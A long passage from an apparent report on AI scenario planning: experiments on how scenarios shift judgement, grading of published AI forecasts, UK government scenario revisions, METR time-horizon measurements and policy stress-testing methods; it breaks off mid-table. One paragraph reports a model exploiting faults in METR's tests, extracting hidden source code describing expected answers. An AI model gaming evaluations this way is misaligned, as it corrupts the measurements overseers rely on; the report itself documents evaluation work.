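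The wording of the question also matters. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the causes behind COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices. They then asked one group for "probable" high and low values some months ahead, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones.

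For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. Cohen's d, the usual measure of such effects, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Comparing the "surprising" group with the "probable" group gave a d of 0.85 for house prices but only 0.33 for deaths. Comparing it with the "plausible" group gave 0.66 for house prices and 0.29 for deaths.

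For house prices, the values produced by "plausible" and "probable" differed by 0.27. The researchers report this difference as significant in their results, but say in their summary that the two words produced similar values. Their p-values appear to be one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for this difference, so the summary is safer to rely on. Scenario writers usually ask for plausible futures because they expect the word to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" does, but in this experiment it hardly did.

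The participants worked alone, and every group saw ready-made diagrams, so the result is more about the wording of the question than about scenarios in general. Derbyshire and colleagues wanted people to consider more extreme outcomes and did not test whether the wider ranges made better forecasts.

### Do scenarios change decisions?

The transport workshops show how strongly a single scenario can influence experts. By lunchtime at the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgements had changed. Of these changes, 47 per cent were in favour of the investment being judged. The share was 63 per cent for investments the group had voted useful in its scenario and 31 per cent for those it had voted wasteful.

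Phadnis and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for these differences. A two-sided binomial calculation from their published figures gives roughly 0.01 to 0.02, and even that assumes one expert's many answers are independent. The pattern is still believable. It is also a little alarming, because the experts were advising on what to build in the real world, yet their advice moved towards whatever suited a scenario they had received by chance.

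After reading one scenario, experts changed about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been completely certain about, compared with more than 70 per cent of the others. They may have discounted a scenario that didn't fit their views. But some of the difference comes from the confidence scale, because someone already at the top can't become more confident.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed money to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that type of infrastructure. After the experts had compared all the scenarios, the least flexible strategy's share of their choices fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the combined share of the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 per cent. The experts were told in the questionnaire how flexible each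 strategy was, which may have suggested to them which answer was wanted. There was also no comparison group that spent the day discussing the same investments without scenarios.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) made the comparison that these workshops lacked. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, they asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the full range of uncertainty. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

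A robust choice isn't always the better one. Suppose one strategy earns £100 million in nine out of ten equally likely futures and nothing in the tenth, while another earns £80 million in all ten. The second is more robust, but the first earns more on average, at £90 million. The second is preferable if a single failure would ruin the fishing towns, but not if the government could easily cover the loss.

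Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. This is a real improvement, because a change in wording alone is no reason to change a decision. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

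*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) did have an external measure of success. Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which a strategy that had worked stopped working. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, which made them more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if they had been very successful with the old strategy. This is some of the better evidence that scenarios can improve a decision, though only in a game where players had to change strategy to succeed. If the old strategy had still been the best one, the same willingness to switch would have made their results worse.

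### Do better results follow?

Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In one production-planning experiment, participants who received best-case and worst-case scenarios made less accurate forecasts and chose production levels further from the optimum. Apparently, they focused on the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other, so they mistook random fluctuations for lasting changes. This is a reason not to add scenarios where past data already support a good forecast, but it is less relevant to questions about AI for which no such data exist.

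Evidence from real organisations is weaker. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more money and staff for scenario planning. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how each company would have performed without scenario planning, and chance events over the following decade could easily hide a modest benefit.

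Satisfaction surveys don't solve this problem, because people who have spent an interesting day with colleagues may say it improved their thinking whether or not it did. The students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study became more confident about the distant future after reading stories about it, so participants' feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for scoring their judgements.

Company case studies have a different fault. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of apparent success stories that are "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they don't show how the method works or what its limits are. Companies have little reason to publicise exercises that achieved nothing, and even Shell's famous success looks less clear once historians check the documents.

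Studying failures helps somewhat. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a documented failure and finds that interviewing participants beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation will be. If so, some successes may have come from organisations that were already willing to change. A case study can still describe who resisted a scenario and why, which an experiment with students working alone at a computer would miss.

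### How to run a scenario exercise

The most useful precaution is to have participants write down their estimates privately before they read anything, and again afterwards. Otherwise they may not notice how much a story has changed their views. They should also give a reason for each change, and a story's vividness is not a good reason. After the exercise, they can group the possible futures into classes that don't overlap, add one for "something else" and make the probabilities total 100 per cent. Tetlock's results suggest that this matters most for open-minded people.

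Using several contrasting scenarios is still sensible, because the transport experts' advice shifted so readily towards the scenario they had read. To limit contrast effects, participants can write down what each scenario implies before they see the next. Organisers can also start different groups on different scenarios and compare their recommendations. An investment that only one group favours may depend on assumptions that the other groups don't share.

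Organisers who want to find neglected dangers should ask for surprising outcomes as well as plausible ones. They should keep the surprising answers separate from any 90 per cent ranges, since a value offered as surprising is not a forecast.

A government could also test an AI scenario catalogue directly by randomly assigning half of a group of officials to read it and the other half to read a briefing of the same length with the same facts but no stories. Both halves would then make forecasts that could be checked within a year and choose between several policies. Scoring the forecasts would show whether the stories improved accuracy, and independent reviewers who didn't know which document each official had read could assess the policy choices.

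Such a test would need more people than a typical workshop has. For the standard 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, each half would need about 175 officials. The word "surprising" had an effect of roughly that size on estimates of COVID-19 deaths. Detecting an effect of 0.85 would take only about 23 officials in each half, but the effect of that size in the wording experiment was on the width of people's ranges, which is much easier to change than their accuracy.

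## How have published scenarios fared, and can we tell which path we are on?

Several AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. The most detailed ones have mostly been right about the direction of AI progress, but less accurate about its pace and how people would use it. Even a good record so far does not show which takeoff path the world is on, because paths that later diverge widely can look almost the same for the first year.

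### A story from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story with an entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. He was trying to be as realistic as he could, so readers can fairly score it as a forecast. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 claims from the first three entries. By its yearly figures, 19 were totally correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were totally incorrect. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.)

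The story was right about 7 of 9 claims for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Accuracy should decline somewhat because each entry builds on the one before, but with so few claims, part of the decline may be due to chance.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author later helped write *AI 2027*, lists some of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen, even though AI became quite capable of writing it.

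Some claims are hard to grade. Kokotajlo's entry for 2024 described chatbot growth as slowing because chatbots had already captured most of their users. Some commentators had a similar impression at the time, and at least one reader counted the claim as a clear success. But according to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million.

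Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". They are impressive, but people are rereading this story partly because it proved accurate. Judging how reliable such stories are in general would require grading a full set of them from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

### Grading AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, compares the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario with events. It puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

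For example, in *AI 2027* the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and took six months, until October, to reach $500 billion, which on a simple calculation is a third of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
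| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top US companies |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged across categories to stop that subject from dominating, and got results between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In July 2026 the group revised its estimate of the pace to nearer 75 per cent, which is a separate result from that mean.

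At 65 per cent of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation slows every part of the scenario by the same factor, although revenue was ahead of schedule and coding scores were well behind.

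An average can also hide the error that matters most. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the example of an earlier forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent, an error large enough to spoil the forecast.

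The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for a little caution, although they published a spreadsheet of their judgements and the headline result is hardly flattering. Some judgements could have gone either way. For example, METR's time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

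The score for research speed-up was low partly because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project says it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

Most of the descriptions in *AI 2027* held up. AI agents that book trips and order food appeared in 2025 and struggled to find many users. But *AI 2027* admits that some of its claims were already true when it came out. Others are hard to check, since nobody can verify from a test score that a model shares its developers' goals.

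The error about the companies' lead may matter more than a missed coding score. Much of the plot depends on one American company being so far ahead that its decision about Agent-4 settles what happens next. If three companies reach that point within weeks of each other, one company's caution will achieve much less.

### Other people's gradings

Outsiders have checked *AI 2027* too, though they often rely on the authors' own figures. In comments on an assessment at Second Thoughts, one of the original graders said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario, and that the leading company's valuation seemed to have roughly caught up with it.

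*AI 2027* made many of the same errors as other forecasts from the time. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting shouldn't make forecasters as a whole change their views much. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores.

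*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its eight main predictions to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. That error weakens the essay's argument about geopolitics, because an advantage over China is harder to keep if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best. The grader also specified in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

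Several of these gradings cover only a year or two, and none can yet test the most important claims, which concern what happens once AI does most AI research. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the whole field's main weaknesses.

### How the UK rewrote its scenarios

Nobody can score the UK government's scenarios this way, because they include no predictions. But the government published a comparison of its 2023 and 2026 editions, which shows what it thought needed changing after less than three years.

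| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1 to 3 (the comparison gives 2); adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1; cooperation down from 2 to 1 |
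| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

These scores can mislead because the scale changed. The AI "Wild West" scenario scored 3 for capability and described "moderately capable" systems. Its successor scores 1, although the AI in it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

The low end of the capability scale changed most. In the Government Office for Science's 2023 edition, the lowest capability path to 2030 limited AI to "call and response", where a person asks for something and the system answers. In the AI Disappoints scenario, AI systems struggled with complex reasoning and usually needed close supervision. By June 2026 the office was describing existing systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields, so AI had passed the 2023 edition's minimum for 2030 about four years early.

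In the new edition's slowest path for 2030, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. The edition also mentions early signs that AI could already do some coding tasks lasting weeks, so the software part of this minimum may have been met before publication.

The top of the scale changed less, because the most advanced scenario in the 2023 edition was already an early form of AGI that could improve itself. That edition listed superintelligence as a "wildcard", meaning possible but unlikely by 2030. In 2026 the office made Take-Off, a scenario much like that wildcard, one of its five main scenarios.

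AI Disappoints also predicted a dated event, an "AI bust" in 2025, in which investors withdrew their money and caused a brief financial crisis. The office wrote this in 2023 and published it in April 2025. But capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The new slow scenario still includes a market correction, but in 2028.

### Faulting a scenario set that predicts nothing

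The office had warned in the first edition that parts of it might soon become dated, so it can't be accused of false confidence. But a scenario set still fails if something important happens that none of its scenarios allows for, because officials who relied on it will have tested their plans against the wrong futures. The 2026 set would fail in this way if AI progress stopped almost completely.

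A set of scenarios can also leave out a factor that turns out to matter. The 2023 edition had no separate axis for job losses, so a department using it could not easily ask what would happen if nearly every company adopted AI but kept its staff.

A range can also go out of date. If events by 2026 have already ruled out part of a range for 2030, that part wastes the reader's time, and it can be dangerous if officials keep treating AI Disappoints as the cautious option. This happened to the low end of the first edition's range. Many forecasters also underestimated progress over those years, so the error doesn't show that the office was careless, but it does suggest that AI scenarios need revising much more often than every three years.

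Widening the range of scenarios is not enough by itself. A set that runs from no progress to superintelligence next month could never be proved wrong, but officials would learn very little from it about what to prepare for. Publishers could instead state in advance which developments would make them withdraw or rewrite a scenario, much as the grader of *Situational Awareness* did for each verdict.

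### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how fast AI is advancing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the original method. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then had AI models attempt the same ones. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to each model's results that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. A simple form of this curve is

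P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only four. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for two days, or that it needs 16 hours to do the task.

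The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

By spring 2026 the longest measured horizon was at least 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). At 89 days per doubling, AI would get there in about 10 months, in early 2027. At 131 days, it would take about 15 months, until mid-2027. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, it would take almost two years, until spring 2028.

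All three dates are well before 2030, when AI in the UK's middle capability path can do tasks that take a person a month. That path seems cautious if the trend continues, but it also requires AI to be reliable and to handle most remote office work, and a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks doesn't show either.

All three assume a constant doubling time, so none is a takeoff in the sense of progress that keeps accelerating. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month after about 13 months, instead of 15 with a constant doubling time. METR would have to date that milestone to within a few weeks to tell accelerating progress from steady progress.

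### How precise are the readings?

METR's measurements are far less precise than that. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few remain to show where its limit lies.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon made many people think progress was speeding up. The estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which is more than the number between 16 hours and a working month. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

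Cheating makes some results even harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited faults in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted these attempts, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too, because they come from a limited number of people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, although the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The error is larger for the most capable models, so it could make the estimated doubling time too short and progress look faster than it was.

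The figures also depend on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The software curve alone is therefore not enough to estimate when AI will transform the economy.

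### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The clearest sign of an approaching takeoff would be AI making AI research much faster. The evidence from 2026 conflicts.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. This large increase is compatible with a fairly modest gain in speed. If the work Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74 per cent would still have to be done, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time and people have to check it.

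Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops from AI to better AI were not yet self-sustaining. But METR estimated in November that AI had helped to roughly double the speed of development at Anthropic. *AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up algorithmic progress 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, so if METR is right, the scenario is about on schedule on a measure where it had seemed to be behind.

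These conclusions can partly be reconciled. METR's estimate came later and compared Anthropic with its own past, and "sustained" is a stricter requirement than a high recent rate. Research can also be twice as fast without being self-sustaining. A company that permanently doubles its speed makes two years of progress every year, but its speed then stays constant, whereas in a self-sustaining loop the speed keeps rising because each improvement helps produce the next. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot check how much of the difference these explanations cover.

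On 20 November METR published another update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are much longer or more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

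That result counts against an immediate takeoff driven by software alone, because the argument for such a takeoff relies heavily on AI acquiring good research taste. It is weaker evidence against one in 2027 or 2028. Companies can train AI most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and nobody knows how much of the resulting skill will carry over to choosing a research direction. Models might improve quickly at judgement once companies find a way to train it, or stay poor at it for years.

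### Why different paths start out alike

In the simple feedback model, r measures the returns to research, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The table shows three paths in which AI software takes six months to double for the first time, and gives its level afterwards as a multiple of its starting level.

| r | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 14 |
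| 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 4.4 | 31 | 590 |

After one year, the fastest path is only about 30 per cent ahead of the slowest, a gap no larger than the correction METR suggests for noisy task lengths alone. After three years, it is about 43 times as far along. By the time measurements this noisy could clearly separate the paths, much of the time to respond would have passed.

The real paths are harder to separate than these. Companies are buying more chips and hiring more people while AI gets better at research, so progress can speed up for several reasons at once. A faster trend in 2026 might come from AI improving AI, or from a temporary rise in investment. A temporary slowdown could mean that returns are diminishing, or only that a new data centre is late. The data available in November 2026 fit both a takeoff that began this year and several more years of fast but steady progress, but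 they do not fit the AI Disappoints scenario.

### Measurements that could separate them

Longer tasks would let METR follow several more doublings and see whether the doubling time gets shorter. But these tasks are expensive to produce. Having one person complete each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours of skilled work, and METR would want several people for each task because people differ so much in speed.

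Another useful measurement would separate the contribution of AI from the contribution of chips. An AI company could record how much less computing power it needs each quarter to train a model of the same quality, and how much computing power and human labour it used to find those savings. Software feedback is probably strengthening if the savings keep coming faster while the company's research resources stay the same, but probably not if they speed up only when the company buys more chips.

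METR has tried something similar on a small scale with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher produce the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the human above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt, starting from an already highly optimised program. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

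Real AI research costs far more than that, so these models were still a long way from replacing the people who do it. The human figure is very uncertain, and a program that volunteers have already improved 82 times may be unusually hard to improve further. But repeating the test with each new model could show whether AI is becoming good value at the scale of a whole research programme, which would be more informative than another rise in the amount of code AI writes.

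Tests of judgement matter for the same reason. If METR's staff began to use evaluations that AI had designed, or experienced researchers regularly preferred an AI's choice of experiments to their own, one of the main obstacles to a software-driven takeoff would be disappearing. If models scored low on these tests and barely improved over several generations, that would be evidence for a slower path.

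Outsiders also need to see the results soon enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends. In September 2026, METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, and whether the new model would do so. METR had access to the model for ten business days for its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. An independent evaluator with continuous access to the company's research records could answer those questions with much more confidence.

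## How can a plan be tested against a set of scenarios?

A government often has to choose an AI policy before anyone can tell whether AI is heading for a plateau, steady progress or a takeoff. It can still find out in advance where a plan would fail and whether there would be time to change it. Planners can check the plan against each scenario, add a sudden event, work back from a result they want, or use a computer to search for conditions that would make the plan fail.

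### Stress tests, shock tests and backcasting

A stress test checks how a plan performs in each scenario of a set:

1. Write down the plan and a goal that somebody can measure.
2. List the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong.
3. Check each assumption in each scenario.
4. Where one fails, change the plan so that the failure is less likely or does less damage.
5. Test the revised plan again.

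The invented finance ministry plans to train thirty engineers to review AI-written code, and to renegotiate its supplier contracts once an AI system finishes a multi-week project unaided. It assumes that thirty people can read enough of the code, that it will hear when AI reaches the milestone, and that suppliers will accept new terms. Each assumption could fail in one of the UK government's 2026 scenarios. AI writes nearly all code even in Slow Burn, so thirty reviewers may be far too few. In Take-Off, publicly available AI is about six months behind the best systems, so the ministry could learn of the milestone six months late. In Transformation Economy, the UK depends heavily on the United States, and American suppliers would have little reason to renegotiate. The ministry could ask developers for confidential notice of milestones and write a right to renegotiate into its contracts now.

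The Government Office for Science keeps its scenarios broad so that every department can use them, and encourages policy teams to add details from their own fields. It also suggests testing plans against unexpected shocks. In a shock test, planners insert one abrupt event into a scenario and ask who would find out, who would have the authority to act and what they could do that day. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples of such shocks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), including the theft of a company's model, the release of a powerful open-weight model and a sudden increase in what attackers can do.

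Slow Burn's outlook to 2040 warns that a sudden breakthrough after years of slow progress could catch institutions off guard. A ministry that passed the stress test in Slow Burn could fail a test against this shock if it had let its reviewers go because little was happening.

Backcasting starts from a preferred future and works back to the present, which can show that a distant goal needs action now. Suppose a government wants a regulator that, by 2030, can start investigating any serious AI incident within three days. The regulator would have to rehearse with the companies in 2029, so it would need investigators and access to company records by 2028. That requires a law and a budget by the end of 2027, so somebody would have to start drafting the law almost at once. The planners should stress-test this route too, because it assumes that parliament and the companies cooperate, and because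 in Take-Off the most dangerous systems arrive in 2029, before the regulator is ready.

### Robust decision making

Arguments about AI policy often get stuck on how likely a takeoff is. Robust decision making leaves that question until last. Its aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to produce better decisions, not better predictions. It works as follows:

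1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions they could take, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run the model for each plan under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. The group discusses those conditions, changes the plans and runs the model again.

In an invented example, a labour ministry wants to offer retraining to everyone who loses a job to AI. It plans to open 50,000 places in the first year and 100,000 in each later year. The ministry thinks 100,000, 300,000, 600,000 or a million people could need a place, and that they could lose their jobs over one, two, three, four or five years, which makes 20 cases. The plan succeeds in a case if it has opened enough places in total by the end of the period.

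| Years over which people lose their jobs | Total places, starting with 50,000 | Total places, starting with 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 750,000 | 3 million |
| 5 | 1.55 million | 6.2 million |

The original plan fails in 10 of the 20 cases. It works for a million job losses over five years but not for 100,000 in one year, so the speed of job losses matters as well as their number. Starting with 200,000 places leaves four failures, three of them in the one-year column. The ministry can now ask whether job losses that fast are likely enough to justify the extra cost, which is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. The 20 cases are not equally likely, so four failures do not mean a 20 per cent chance of failure.

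Robust decision making has roots in an argument at RAND during the Falklands War of 1982. While the British fleet was sailing south, sceptics challenged the builders of RAND's combat simulations to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics reasonably wondered what such insight was worth. The method gives a partial answer, because a model that can't predict a war's outcome can still show which plans would fail if, say, enemy missiles worked better than expected.

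The simple feedback model of takeoff could be useful in the same way. Nobody knows the returns to research, r, well enough to predict AI progress with the model, but a ministry could check whether its plan still works when r is 0.7, 1 and 1.2. Running more cases won't expose a weakness that depends on something the model leaves out. For example, a ministry using a model without politics wouldn't discover that its plan fails if the government nationalises the leading company.

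### Plans that change on a trigger

When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, Dutch water planners had to update strategies built on the old ones, a problem AI planners will recognise. Researchers in the Netherlands responded with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that depends less on any particular set of scenarios.

Planners using this method first work out the conditions under which a measure stops meeting its goal. For instance, a dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by one metre. The planners use scenarios only to estimate when that might happen, so a new set of scenarios changes the estimated dates but not the limit. They then list what could replace the measure, such as a higher dike or a move to higher ground, and check which early choices would rule out later ones. The finished plan has a few actions to take now, some options to keep open, and triggers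 for starting the next action.

A trigger has to come well before the limit, because the next action takes time. If a measured quantity doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger should be no higher than

trigger level = danger level / 2^(L/d).

Suppose a government decides that AI able to complete six-month software projects, or about 1,000 hours of skilled work, would be dangerous without inspections. It would need 18 months to set up an inspectorate. The table uses METR's three estimates of how fast time horizons double. Its last column shows how much warning the government would get from a trigger at 80 hours, or two working weeks.

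| Doubling time | Latest safe trigger for an 18-month response | Warning from an 80-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 168 hours | 26 months |
| 131 days | 55 hours | 16 months |
| 89 days | 14 hours | 11 months |

The 80-hour trigger gives the government enough time only at the slowest pace. AI had already passed the latest safe trigger for the fastest pace by spring 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was at least 16 hours. If progress accelerates, the government has even less time.

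Lower triggers cause more false alarms, especially with measurements as noisy as these. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was too uncertain to show whether the model had passed 55 hours. One solution is to take small, reversible steps after an early, uncertain signal and save larger ones for stronger evidence. Another is to do the slow work beforehand. If the government had already passed the law and hired the inspectors, and needed only three months to begin inspections, it could set the trigger at about 490 hours even at the fastest pace.

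### Three rules and three answers

Once planners know how each plan performs in each scenario, they still have to choose a plan. In the following invented example, a government can wait, prepare fully now, or follow a staged plan that starts small and expands if a trigger occurs. Higher payoffs are better.

| Plan | Plateau | Steady progress | Takeoff | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
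|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 55 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare now | 40 | 60 | 60 | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 75 | 65 | 30 | 68.5 | 30 | 30 |

Expected value is the average payoff weighted by probability. If the chances are 70 per cent for a plateau, 20 per cent for steady progress and 10 per cent for takeoff, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.1 × 0 = 74, the highest of the three plans. A government that wants the best worst case would prepare now, since that plan never scores below 40.

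Regret is how far a plan's score falls short of the best plan's score in the scenario that occurs. Waiting has a regret of 60 in a takeoff, because preparing would have scored 60 and waiting scores 0. The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 30. The government could therefore defend any of the three plans with a respectable decision rule.

Removing the takeoff scenario changes the result under two of the rules, although nobody has learned anything about AI or altered any plan. The staged plan now has the best worst case, at 65, and waiting now has the smallest maximum regret, at 10. Waiting still has the highest expected value.

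The choice of scenarios is therefore part of the decision. Whoever draws up the list settles much of the dispute over probabilities in advance, even though the worst-case and regret rules seem to avoid it. A takeoff can affect the result only if it is on the list, and then it counts in full even if its chance is one in a million. An official who wants to wait could get that answer from the regret rule by calling takeoff too speculative to include.

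The choice also depends on which plans are compared. Suppose, with all three scenarios included, somebody proposes a crash programme that scores 0 in a plateau, 20 with steady progress and 95 in a takeoff. Under the regret rule, the government would reject it, since its largest regret is 90. But its high score in a takeoff raises the staged plan's largest regret to 65, while that of preparing now stays at 50. Adding the rejected programme therefore switches the government's choice from the staged plan to preparing now.

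A government can guard against this by reporting the result with and without each scenario, and by having someone other than the plan's sponsor choose the scenarios. It can also calculate how likely a takeoff must be before the best plan changes. If the other two scenarios keep their relative odds, waiting has the highest expected value until the probability of a takeoff reaches about 24 per cent. The staged plan is then best up to about 49 per cent, and preparing now is best above that.

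### Incident reporting in five scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor include adverse event reporting among the policies that would help no matter how AI develops. The table uses the UK's 2026 scenarios to test that claim for a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator.

| Scenario | How reports could help | Where the law could fall short |
|---|---|---|
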